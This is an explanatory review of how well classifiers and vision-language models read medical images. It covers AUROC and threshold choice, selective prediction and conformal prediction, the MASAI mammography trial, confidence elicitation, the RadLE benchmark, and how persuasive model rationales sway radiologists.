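GPT-5.2 flagged more cancers than the radiologists did, and Alarifi and colleagues suggest that it could serve as a second check. But a positive from GPT-5.2 multiplies the odds of cancer by only 1.06, compared with 1.9 for a positive from a radiologist. Its accuracy was 62%, one point higher than if it had flagged every mammogram, which would have caught all 61 cancers. It identified the correct breast in only 37 of the 61 cancers (60.7%), where guessing would get about half. Experts who reviewed the images found that many of its false alarms were benign structures or artefacts at the edge of the picture.

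Women whose mammograms look clearly normal seldom have a biopsy, so the 39 benign cases were unusually suspicious. Both GPT-5.2 and the radiologists would probably clear a larger share of women in an ordinary screening programme than they did in this sample.

### Poor perception or a badly placed threshold

A model that misses nearly every case may be unable to detect the disease, or it may detect signs of it but have too high a threshold for answering Yes. AUROC can distinguish these two failures because, unlike sensitivity, it does not depend on the threshold.

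In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs*, Haupt, Bischoff and colleagues (2026) tested how well GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro detect an enlarged heart, pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) and pleural effusion. Each finding had its own set of 1,500 radiographs, half of them positive. The contrast was clearest for edema.

| Model | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
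|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.836 | 4.3% | above 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.761 | 87.6% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.745 | 97.3% | 24.1% |

GPT-5.4 missed about 96% of the edema cases, yet it ranked the films by likelihood of edema more accurately than the other two models did. Its AUROC, which measures this ranking, was also the highest for an enlarged heart (0.859) and effusion (0.883), although it detected only 29.3% of enlarged hearts and 42.4% of effusions.

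To compute the AUROC, the researchers asked each model for a confidence from 0 to 100 along with its answer. They turned "present" with a confidence of 80 into a score of 0.80, and "absent" with a confidence of 80 into 0.20. A hospital could use the same score with a lower threshold, so that a low-confidence "absent" would count as positive.

Haupt and colleagues do not report what a better threshold would have achieved, but a rough estimate is possible. If the scores of positive and negative films follow two bell curves of equal width, the best threshold lies midway between them, and sensitivity and specificity are then both equal to

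Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC) / √2)

Here Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. For Inception v3's AUROC of 0.905, the formula gives 82%, which matches the balanced accuracy in the wrist study. For GPT-5.4 on edema, it gives about 75%, but the actual balanced accuracy was about 52%. Real confidence figures cluster around round numbers, so the true gain could be smaller.

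The same formula gives about 50% for GPT-4o on wrists, where its AUROC was 0.49, so moving the threshold would only have exchanged missed fractures for false alarms. It is unclear whether moving the threshold would have helped GPT-5.2 on mammograms, because the researchers computed no AUROC, but its trouble with left and right suggests that perception was at least part of the problem.

A poor method of extracting a model's score can also lower its AUROC. Wienholt and colleagues found that MedGemma-27B recognised no normal films until they moved its threshold. They also asked the model to write down a probability. These written probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.743 on the CheXpert radiographs, compared with 0.819 for the probabilities of the tokens "yes" and "no". GPT-4o's token probabilities might likewise have been more informative about wrists than its stated confidence.

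No single threshold suits every finding, as two more results for MedGemma-27B illustrate:

| Finding | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.5 (default) | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| Pleural effusion | 0.072 | 85.0% | 79.2% |
| Tubes and other devices | 0.5 (default) | 99.4% | 10.8% |
| Tubes and other devices | 0.899 | 74.0% | 81.9% |

The best threshold was below 0.5 for 11 of the 13 chest findings. Setting these thresholds requires labelled images, ideally from the hospital that will use the model, so even a "zero-shot" model benefits from local examples. No threshold would make MedGemma-27B reliable at detecting glaucoma in photographs of the back of the eye, because its AUROC was 0.494, about the same as chance.

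The newer general models are now close to an older specialist at ranking chest X-rays by how likely they are to show a finding. CheXNeXt, a chest X-ray classifier from 2018, had an AUROC of 0.831 for an enlarged heart, 0.924 for edema and 0.901 for effusion. GPT-5.4 is slightly ahead on the heart, slightly behind on effusion and well behind on edema. Haupt and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison, since the two systems were tested on different films with different labels. Their test also left out films with more than one of the three findings, which probably made it easier.

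### Locating the finding

A correct diagnosis is more convincing if the model can also show where the disease is. In *Beyond Diagnosis*, Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025) laid an eight-by-eight grid over chest radiographs, told each model which of nine findings was present, and asked it to choose the cell that best showed that finding. An answer normally counted as correct if at least half the cell lay inside the area radiologists had outlined.

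| Reader | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists | 80.1% |
| DenseNet-121 (classifier) | 59.9% |
| GPT-5 | 49.7% |
| GPT-4o | 39.1% |
| MedGemma-27B | 17.7% |
| Random choice of cell | 11.9% |

The figures for the radiologists and the classifier come from earlier work on the same images, which scored a single point instead of a cell. The classifier was trained to label radiographs, not to locate findings, and the researchers took the peak of its saliency map as its answer. It still scored ten percentage points higher than GPT-5.

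Some findings are much easier to locate than others. GPT-4o located an enlarged heart correctly 89.1% of the time, mostly by choosing cells near the centre, where the heart nearly always is. It also kept choosing the centre for edema, although the fluid is in the lungs. GPT-5 spread its answers over the lungs, and it chose a part of the body where the finding could not be in only 6.3% of its answers, compared with 18.0% for GPT-4o and 29.9% for MedGemma. Still, in one case both GPT models placed a collapsed lung in the shoulder.

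Three solved examples raised GPT-5's accuracy only to 52.1%, but they raised MedGemma's to 32.0%. MedGemma's failure may therefore have come partly from trouble with the unfamiliar grid rather than an inability to detect the disease. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and its successors may do better.

### Specialist classifiers in 2026

The clearest recent comparison of a multimodal model with a strong specialist classifier is on melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer. In *GPT Fusion* (August 2026), Frederickson, Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and two classifiers on 1,009 skin lesions from a collection that neither classifier had trained on. One classifier was an ensemble of 90 networks that had won a melanoma competition, and the other was a single ResNet-50 that the team had trained to recognise 48 skin conditions.

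| System | Melanoma: sensitivity | Melanoma: specificity | Melanoma: AUROC | Any skin cancer: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72.0% | 60.6% | 0.750 | 0.806 |
| ResNet-50 | 67.2% | 72.3% | 0.743 | 0.760 |
| Ensemble of 90 networks | 85.2% | 88.0% | 0.924 | 0.859 |
| GPT-5.5 with the classifiers' results | 85.2% | 87.5% | 0.923 | 0.894 |

The ensemble was far better than GPT-5.5 at recognising melanoma, and the choice of threshold can't explain the difference in AUROC. But ResNet-50, also a trained classifier, ranked melanomas no better than GPT-5.5 did. Frederickson and colleagues attribute its weakness to its older design and to training on a single, standardised collection. The second problem is a form of distribution shift, which also affected the pneumonia classifier in Indiana.

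The ensemble's lead shrank when the task changed from detecting melanoma to detecting any skin cancer, because the ensemble had learned to recognise only melanoma. GPT-5.5, which has no fixed list of labels, did better on the wider task than on the narrow one.

In the last row of the table, GPT-5.5 received no images, only the diagnoses and probabilities from the two classifiers. It did as well as the ensemble on melanoma and better than either classifier on skin cancer in general. The team credits GPT-5.5's reasoning but did not compare the model with a simple weighted average of the classifiers' scores, which might have worked as well.

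In *Comparison of Multimodal Large Language Models and Oral and Maxillofacial Radiologists*, Çapar, Hasırcı and colleagues (2026) tested how well two expert radiologists and three vision-language models detected unexpected findings on panoramic dental radiographs, using three-dimensional scans as the reference standard. The radiologists found 89.5% and 91.6% of these findings, while the models found between 75.1% and 83.1%. The gap was wider for the most serious findings, of which the models detected between 62.9% and 78.0% and the radiologists more than 90%.

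Commercial classifiers are not all excellent either. Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, reviewed 21 studies, five of which measured the accuracy of fracture classifiers on their own. Sensitivity ranged from 82% to 92% and specificity from 69% to 89%. At a fracture prevalence of 20%, about 40% to 67% of positive results would be correct, depending on the study. Inception v3's sensitivity of 75% on children's wrists is below the sensitivity range above, so either it was a modest classifier or its test was unusually hard.

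The lowest figures come from a study of 94 patients that used CT scans to determine who had a fracture. The classifier had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 69%, compared with 92% and 88% for a radiologist. Commercial products also miss many cases of certain conditions, which an average does not show. One detected only 60% of dislocations and 25% of joint effusions, and another detected 68% of cases of a type of elbow fracture in children that often leads to legal claims.

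Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues rate the strength of the evidence as low for classifiers that read radiographs alone and very low for generative models. Only three of the 21 studies tested generative models, and only one study, a mammography trial, was randomised. The review therefore cannot show that commercial classifiers beat the vision-language models of late 2026, but it provides a realistic standard for those models to meet.

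### Large general models and small medical ones

General vision-language models can answer some medical questions more accurately than models trained for medicine. *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (Xue, Quadri and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on photographs of 20 chronic wounds, with 12 questions about each wound, from its cause to the best dressing. ChatGPT answered 72.5% correctly and Claude 62.1%. The best medical model, HuluMed, answered 40.0% correctly, and MedGemma-27B 17.5%.

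Most of the 12 questions were about treatment, so this was largely a test of medical judgement. The scoring also counted any hedged answer as wrong, even if it pointed to the right treatment. Claude lost many points this way, and MedGemma-27B probably lost some too, because it often gave no direct answer. Guessing on just the five questions marked as yes-or-no would have earned about 21% on average, more than MedGemma-27B's total. Its score is therefore better evidence that it had trouble following instructions than that it read images poorly.

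A small medical model can beat a large general one at plain image classification. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) compares the four-billion-parameter MedGemma 1.5 with a general model of the same size and with Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025.

| Test | MedGemma 1.5 4B | Qwen3-VL 4B | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye photographs, accuracy | 76.8% | 41.9% | 63.4% |
| Tissue samples, accuracy | 70.0% | 41.8% | 59.1% |
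| Skin conditions, accuracy | 73.5% | 68.0% | 84.0% |
| CheXpert radiographs, F1 | 48.2% | 33.5% | 51.2% |

MedGemma 1.5 beat Qwen3-VL on all four tests and Gemini 3 Pro on two. Google's researchers kept the test images out of MedGemma's training, but some came from collections that also supplied training images. The researchers also adjusted the prompts to suit MedGemma. Both the shared collections and the adjusted prompts would favour Google's small model. Gemini still led on skin conditions, which shows that size and broad training can outweigh specialised training.

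### What training on the task changes

MedGemma and the general Gemma 3 models share an architecture, so comparing them better isolates the effect of medical training. Wienholt and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B had an average AUROC of 0.535 on the CheXpert radiographs, little better than guessing, while MedGemma-27B had 0.819. The four-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and MedGemma had 0.519 and 0.790 respectively. MedGemma's developers had not used CheXpert in training, so memorised labels do not explain its scores. Medical training accounted for nearly all the ability to rank these radiographs, and making the model almost seven times larger added very little.

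The benefit of medical training did not extend to every kind of image or every task. On one collection of skin lesions, Gemma 3 27B scored 0.749 and MedGemma-27B only 0.701, although MedGemma's training had included skin images. When Gosai and colleagues asked for the location of a finding without providing examples, the two models both did poorly, scoring 17.6% and 17.7%.

MedGemma became better at marking locations on chest radiographs after its developers trained it for the task. The first four-billion-parameter version scored 3.1%, measured by how much the boxes it drew overlapped with the correct ones. MedGemma 1.5, which has the same design and size but was trained on nearly 40,000 examples of this kind, scored 38.0%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 39.1%. The new training images came from the same collection as the test images, so the gain may be smaller at another hospital.

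Training a model for one task can make it less capable at others. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models could judge if two medical images line up correctly, which is a visual check rather than a diagnosis. Models the researchers fine-tuned for this task matched or beat the leading general models on it, but did worse when the task changed. The melanoma ensemble was similarly less impressive on other skin cancers.

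Fine-tuning may not always fully close the gap with a classifier. It did for everyday photographs, where LLaVA matched an ordinary classifier after training on the same ImageNet pictures, but medical images may be harder. *Lost in the Hype* (2026) fine-tuned 14 open medical vision-language models separately on each of its datasets and compared them with 23 conventional image classifiers. It reports a "performance degradation" in the vision-language models despite the fine-tuning.

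That finding suggests that vision-language models lack more than task training. One possible explanation is that details are lost between the image encoder and the written answer, and the study looked for such losses by training simple classifiers on the models' internal features. Another is the fine-tuning method, which adjusts only a small set of added weights, not the original ones, so more thorough training might work better.

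In the missing experiment on children's wrists, researchers would train an open vision-language model on the same radiographs as Inception v3, choose both thresholds on the same separate set of children, and test both systems at another hospital. Any remaining difference would be much less likely to be due to unequal training.

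## Handing doubtful cases to a person

The wrist study required an answer for every child, but a hospital can let a system answer the clear cases and pass the rest to a radiologist. Researchers call this selective prediction. It can make a mediocre system useful if the system's confidence is usually lower on the cases it gets wrong.

### Error against coverage

Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers. For a confidence threshold t:

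coverage(t) = cases with confidence of at least t / all cases

selective error(t) = wrong answers with confidence of at least t / all answers with confidence of at least t

Suppose a classifier reads ten radiographs with these results:

| Confidence | 99% | 97% | 95% | 91% | 88% | 82% | 74% | 66% | 58% | 53% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Right | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

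If the classifier answers every case, it gets three of ten wrong. With a confidence threshold of 70%, it answers seven and gets one wrong, an error of 14% at 70% coverage. With a threshold of 90%, it answers four and gets none wrong. A risk-coverage curve plots error against coverage for every threshold. If confidence had nothing to do with being right, the curve would stay at about 30% however many cases the classifier handed over.

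Only the order of the confidences affects this curve. If all ten confidences were 20 points lower, the expected calibration error would change, but a threshold of 50% would select the same seven films. An overconfident classifier can therefore still hand over the right cases. The vision-language models in the wrist study could not, because Gemini 1.5 Pro gave nearly every film the same confidence and GPT-4o was more confident when it was wrong.

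The person makes mistakes too, so the error of the whole arrangement is

coverage × selective error + (1 − coverage) × the person's error on the cases handed over

If the radiologist misreads one of the three films handed over in the example, the total is two errors in ten. The radiologist's error rate has to be measured on difficult cases like these, where it can be much higher than usual. Gueta (2026), in the Hebrew article *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success*, reports an Israeli study in which professionals read only about 37% of difficult radiographs correctly but remained very confident.

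Yesil (2026), in *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors*, describes a test of selective prediction with DenseNet-121, the classifier design from the pneumonia study. It looked for four findings on chest radiographs. For each finding, the software computed the entropy of its probability p:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy, a measure of the classifier's uncertainty, is 1 at a probability of 50%, 0.47 at 10% or 90%, and 0.08 at 1% or 99%. When the entropy for a finding exceeded a set limit, the software left that finding to a radiologist. When the software decided 70% of the findings on the NIH radiographs and left the rest, its balanced accuracy on those it decided was seven to nine points higher, which cut the balanced error by 25% to 36%. Leaving out uncertain findings also improved accuracy when the team trained the classifier on one collection and tested it on another.

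This software may save less than 70% of the work, because it hands over individual findings rather than whole films. If it hands over each of the four findings on 30% of films, independently of the others, a radiologist must check at least one finding on 76% of films (1 − 0.7⁴). Doubtful findings probably tend to occur on the same films, which would lower that figure.

Entropy is also highest at a probability of 50%, so it is a sensible measure of doubt only if the threshold for a positive result is near 50%. MedGemma-27B was best at recognising normal films with a threshold of 0.5%. Films near that threshold have an entropy close to zero, so a limit on entropy would send the wrong films to a person.

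### How many cancers a low score hides

*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, a 2023 analysis, shows the trade-off on real patients. It covers 13,896 mammography examinations that an AI system scored from 1 (least suspicious) to 10. Of the women examined, 1,254 had cancer. Radiologists found 949 of the cancers at screening. The other 305 were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one is due.

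Suppose a program reported "no cancer" for low scores by itself and left the other examinations to radiologists. The published counts give these results:

| Scores the program answers alone | Coverage | Cancers it would miss | Of these, cancers that radiologists had found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9% | 26 (0.9%) | 3 |
| 1 to 5 | 53.8% | 89 (1.2%) | 15 |
| 1 to 8 | 75.6% | 169 (1.6%) | 41 |
| 1 to 9 | 84.5% | 252 (2.1%) | 69 |

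The researchers deliberately included many women with cancer. They made up 9% of the sample, more than ten times the share in ordinary screening, so the error percentages would be far lower in practice. The last column is more useful for deciding whether to use such a program, because it shows how many more cancers a clinic would miss by removing the radiologists. At scores of 1 to 5, the program would take over more than half the reading and miss 15 of the 949 cancers that radiologists had found. Radiologists would also miss most of the other cancers in the third column.

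### Sets of labels with a guarantee

A user of selective prediction has to find a good threshold by trial. Conformal prediction sets the threshold by a rule that comes with a guarantee. The software returns a set of labels instead of a single one, and the true label is in the set with a probability of at least 1 − α, where α is an error rate that the user chooses. The simplest version works with any classifier:

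1. Choose α, say 10%, and collect n labelled cases that the classifier did not train on.
2. For each case, compute the score s = 1 − p(true label). A high score means that the classifier gave the true label a low probability.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the kth, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call this score q.
4. For each new case, return every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.

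With 99 cases and an α of 10%, k is 90. If the 90th score is 0.75, the software returns every label with a probability of at least 25%. A film with probabilities of 80% for pneumonia, 15% for edema and 5% for normal gets only the label "pneumonia". A film with 45%, 40% and 15% for the same three labels gets both "pneumonia" and "edema", and the hospital can pass that film to a radiologist.

If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. So it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true label. The proof does not require an accurate or calibrated classifier, but a poor one has a higher q and returns larger sets.

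The guarantee holds on average across all patients. If 5% of them have a pneumothorax, the software could leave it out of all their sets and still meet the 90% target. A developer can prevent this by calculating a separate q for each label, which requires enough labelled cases of each disease.

The guarantee also does not apply to single-label answers taken alone, which are the ones a hospital would act on without a radiologist. Suppose 60 of 100 patients get one label and 40 get several, and all ten sets that lack the true label are among the 60. The guarantee still holds, but one in six of the single-label answers is wrong.

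Distribution shift removes the guarantee. At a hospital with different scanners or patients, a new score is no longer equally likely to fall at any rank among the old scores. If the true label gets less than 25% for three in ten patients at the new hospital, only 70% of the sets contain it, and the sets may still look normal. The NIH thresholds that missed nearly all the edema at Stanford failed for the same reason. A hospital can restore the guarantee by collecting its own labelled cases and recalculating q, but no recalculation can restore it for the photograph of a teapot, because the true label is not on the list.

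### The MASAI trial

The best evidence that a classifier's score can direct human attention comes from the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The trial compared this practice with using a classifier called Transpara to decide whether one or two radiologists read each examination. Transpara, which *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes as a convolutional network, scored each examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

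The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two arrangements between April 2021 and December 2022, and later excluded 19. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found at screening and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet*, reports the final results after two years of follow-up.

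| | With the classifier | Two radiologists, no classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women (95% confidence interval) | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The trial mainly checked whether 44% fewer readings would let more cancers through. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase in interval cancers of up to 20%. The interval cancer rate with the classifier was 0.88 times the rate without it (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Since 1.18 is below 1.20, the trial showed non-inferiority, meaning that the new arrangement was not worse by more than the agreed margin.

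The trial did not show that the classifier reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval also includes 1. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless has "fewer missed cancer cases" in its title. The difference was 11 women in more than 100,000. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* puts it at 0.21 fewer per 1,000, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also calls the reduction non-significant, though it considers the trial a milestone.

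The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. The published figures match the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers: 338 / (338 + 82) is 80.5%. Screening with the classifier found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so many of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Finding them early helps if they would have become dangerous later, but not if they would never have caused harm.

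Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. The expert panel thinks a real benefit is more likely than overdiagnosis because most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. This view is reasonable, but two years of follow-up cannot confirm it.

MASAI tested a classifier together with radiologists, so 80.5% is their combined sensitivity, not the classifier's alone. The classifier both determined the number of readers and marked suspicious areas, and the trial's results cannot separate the two effects. A radiologist still read every examination, which matters because a low score does not rule out cancer. In the Norwegian comparison of two software versions, apparently of the same product, the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%.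 Both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers.

### Confidence in a language model's answer

hChestXR gives a probability for each finding, so a hospital can set a threshold directly. A model that writes reports gives a probability for each token, and these are hard to turn into confidence in a finding. Suppose a model gives the sentence "There is a pleural effusion" a probability of 40% and "Pleural fluid is present" a probability of 35%. Neither sentence reaches half, although the model assigns at least 75% to the finding.

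One solution is to ask a yes-or-no question and compare the probabilities of the two answers, as Wienholt's team did with MedGemma. This works badly if a model tends to answer Yes to everything. *RadRef* (2026), a method for scoring radiology reports, therefore asks both whether a finding is present and whether the chest is free of it. If p is the probability of "yes" to the first question and a the probability of "yes" to the second, the confidence that the finding is present is

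½ (p + 1 − a)

A model that gives "yes" 90% both times gets 50%, the value for complete uncertainty. A model that gives 90% and 20% gets 85%.

*RadRef* also has the model write five free descriptions of the image and measures how much they agree. If four of the five mention an effusion, the agreement is 80%. This method works even with chatbots that do not reveal token probabilities, but it multiplies the computation needed. It also cannot detect an error that the model makes every time, such as Claude Opus 4.6's errors on whether a wrist fracture extended into the joint.

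The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) states that generative models have no built-in signal of how confident they are in an output. That is too strong for a yes-or-no answer but fair for a whole report. Harrison.ai, which develops this report-writing model, uses software that combines three measurements of the model's internal activity at the last token, including how widely its attention is spread over the input and how much its attention heads disagree. The software displays the result as high, medium or low confidence. Spread-out attention might be a sign of doubt, but it might also be the right way to process a film with several findings. A hospital would need to check on its own cases that "high" answers are right more often than "low" ones.

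The easiest measure to obtain is stated confidence, the number a model writes when asked how sure it is. *Diagnostic Performance and Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (Arun, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 257 radiographs, most showing bone tumours.

| Tool | Average stated confidence | Correct main diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray Interpreter (GPT-4.1) | 91.1% | 36.2% |
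| X-ray Interpreter (Gemini) | 88.6% | 56.1% |
| ChatGPT 5.3 | 85.4% | 52.6% |

All three tools stated higher confidence when they found no tumour than when they found one. This is a more serious problem than overconfidence, which alone would not prevent selective prediction. The GPT-4.1 tool's stated confidence averaged 96.0% when it found no tumour and 84.0% when it found one, and it missed 29.9% of the tumours. A threshold on stated confidence would therefore tend to send radiologists the films on which the tool had already found a tumour and hold back the films it had wrongly cleared. The images came from a public teaching website, so prior exposure may have raised the accuracy figures.

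If a hospital can get token probabilities, they are probably a better starting point than the model's stated confidence, as they were for MedGemma-27B on chest radiographs.

A developer can also let the model decline to answer by adding an option for "none of the listed answers". *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) gave models this option, then replaced the mammogram with a blank image or an unrelated photograph, or removed it. When asked how suspicious the mammogram was, InternVL and Qwen chose the option in 75% to 100% of these cases. Lingshu, a medical model, chose it only for the unrelated photograph, and MedGemma hardly ever chose it.

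The stated confidence in this option varied just as much. Qwen's was nearly 100% whenever it declined, while InternVL's was about zero when there was no image. Software that passed only low-confidence answers to a person would therefore miss Qwen's refusals, so it has to check the answer as well as the confidence.

### Radiology's Last Exam

Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), developed by the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, tests whether models diagnose difficult cases correctly. Its second version also tests whether they decline to diagnose when they should. The first version, from September 2025, had 50 CT scans, MRI scans and radiographs, chosen for their difficulty. Radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45% and GPT-5, the best model, 30%.

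That gap narrowed two months later. In *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 3 Pro the same cases, which they had kept private. The model got 51% right through Google's website and an average of 57% in three runs with more reasoning. Those runs ranged from 52% to 60%, all above the trainees' score and below the radiologists'.

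RadLE 2.0, a 2026 radiology benchmark, has tested 16 models on 200 cases. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, each answer comes with a confidence rating from 0 to 4. A correct answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Out of 2,000 possible points, radiologists scored 988.7 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

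Models that behave very differently can get the same total. With ten points gained or lost for each fully confident answer and none for declining, a model that correctly diagnosed 76 cases with full confidence and declined the other 124 would score 760. So would a model that answered all 200 with full confidence and got 138 right and 62 wrong. The first would be much safer in a hospital that can pass on the cases it declines, because the second would give 62 patients a confident misdiagnosis.

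The scoring also rewards some overconfidence. A wrong answer loses only as many points as a right one gains, so a model that assigns its answer a 55% probability still gains points on average by answering with full confidence. A hospital might require a much higher probability before acting on a diagnosis without a radiologist.

The team therefore publishes separate measures, and different models lead on them. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, nearly matching the radiologists. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored highest on handover, which combines how reliable a model's answers are when it answers alone, the share of cases it answers alone, and how well it passes uncertain cases to a specialist. Several models would have scored much better if they had declined more often. Open and medical models attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

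Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Pro both have successors, so the best scores are probably higher by now. Accuracy improved quickly between the two versions of the test, even allowing for their different cases. But the model that led on accuracy was not the one that led on handing over the right cases, which suggests that this ability does not improve automatically with accuracy.

### Persuasive explanations

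Handing a case to a person protects the patient only if the person judges it independently. A classifier usually gives a radiologist a score or a mark on the image. A language model can also give reasons, and plausible reasons make its advice more convincing even when it is wrong.

Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital measured this effect with ten readers and 100 chest imaging cases. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes the study, which appeared in *Radiology* in August 2026. The readers saw a language model's suggested diagnosis and rationale, and could accept or reject the suggestion. The team also graded the rationales.

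In this study, better rationales increased readers' acceptance of wrong suggestions more than their acceptance of correct ones. They multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by 1.71 and the odds of rejecting a correct one by 0.79. If a reader would otherwise make each mistake 30% of the time, the first would rise to 42% and the second would fall to 25%.

One patient had a growth on the chest wall, a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura. The model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma and described the scan persuasively, and four of five readers accepted the suggestion. In another case, three of five readers first chose a wrong diagnosis, but all five chose the right one, mucormycosis, a fungal infection, after reading the model's explanation.

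Greater expertise cut readers' odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by almost half, while their own confidence helped less. A department that gives doubtful cases to its least experienced doctors, with the model's explanation attached, would therefore lose much of the protection it wanted. As one precaution, the doctor could record a diagnosis before seeing the model's answer, although this would save less time.

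AuntMinnie also reports that descriptions written by experts raised the model's accuracy from 27% to 76%, but the experiment does not support that conclusion because both the model and the input changed. GPT-4o got 27% right from the images, while the newer GPT-5 got 76% right from the descriptions. The descriptions probably helped, but the comparison cannot show how much.

Relying on software may also weaken the skills of the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes. The Decoder cites a 2025 Polish study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before they began using AI. The study was observational, so other changes over the same period could explain part of the drop.

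### What regulators have cleared

*Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) states that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,524 medical devices that use AI by March 2026, 76% of them for radiology. The imaging products that Blake describes mostly detect findings or move urgent scans to the front of the queue. One product, from Aidoc, checks a single CT scan for 14 conditions. Aidoc reports an average sensitivity of 97% and specificity of 98% for the 11 most recently added, but nobody has published an independent check of those figures.

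Some cleared detectors now use foundation models. In September 2026, the FDA cleared a DeepHealth product that detects and marks suspected abnormalities on chest radiographs (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). Hall's *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (2026) describes it as reportedly one of the first of its kind. Because the product marks findings, it still makes the same kinds of errors as other detectors.

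Products that draft whole reports are at an earlier stage. In June 2026, Aidoc announced that the FDA had given its First Read software a Breakthrough Device Designation, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). This status is meant to speed up review and does not allow a company to sell the product. Harrison.ai received the same status in November for its drafting software, which the FDA had not cleared. The company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), notes that only 16% of devices with this status have received marketing authorisation.

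Early results for software that drafts radiology reports are promising. *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes an evaluation of First Read on more than 20,000 CT scans and chest radiographs. When radiologists used the drafts, clinically significant discrepancies in reports fell by 45% for CT and 31% for radiographs. Harrison.ai reports that its drafts cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study and contained 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed. Radiologists could save time because the drafts are good or because they check a draft less thoroughly than they would read the image themselves. The fall in discrepancies with First Read suggests that the first explanation can hold, but First Read is a different product from Harrison.ai's.

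Neither result is as strong as one from a randomised trial like MASAI, in which the classifier scored the mammograms of randomly chosen women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where software flags findings and researchers have run randomised trials. The only randomised study in the review by Diaz-Perdomo's team was also about mammography.

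Blake reports that in September 2026 the company Vara received certification for software that can report normal screening mammograms without a radiologist in 32 European countries. This goes further than MASAI did and is selective prediction in the full sense. Vara also monitors the software's accuracy in use, which could reveal a distribution shift.

MASAI supports this step only indirectly, because radiologists read even the lowest-scoring mammograms. The number of cancers Vara's software misses will depend on its threshold for "normal".
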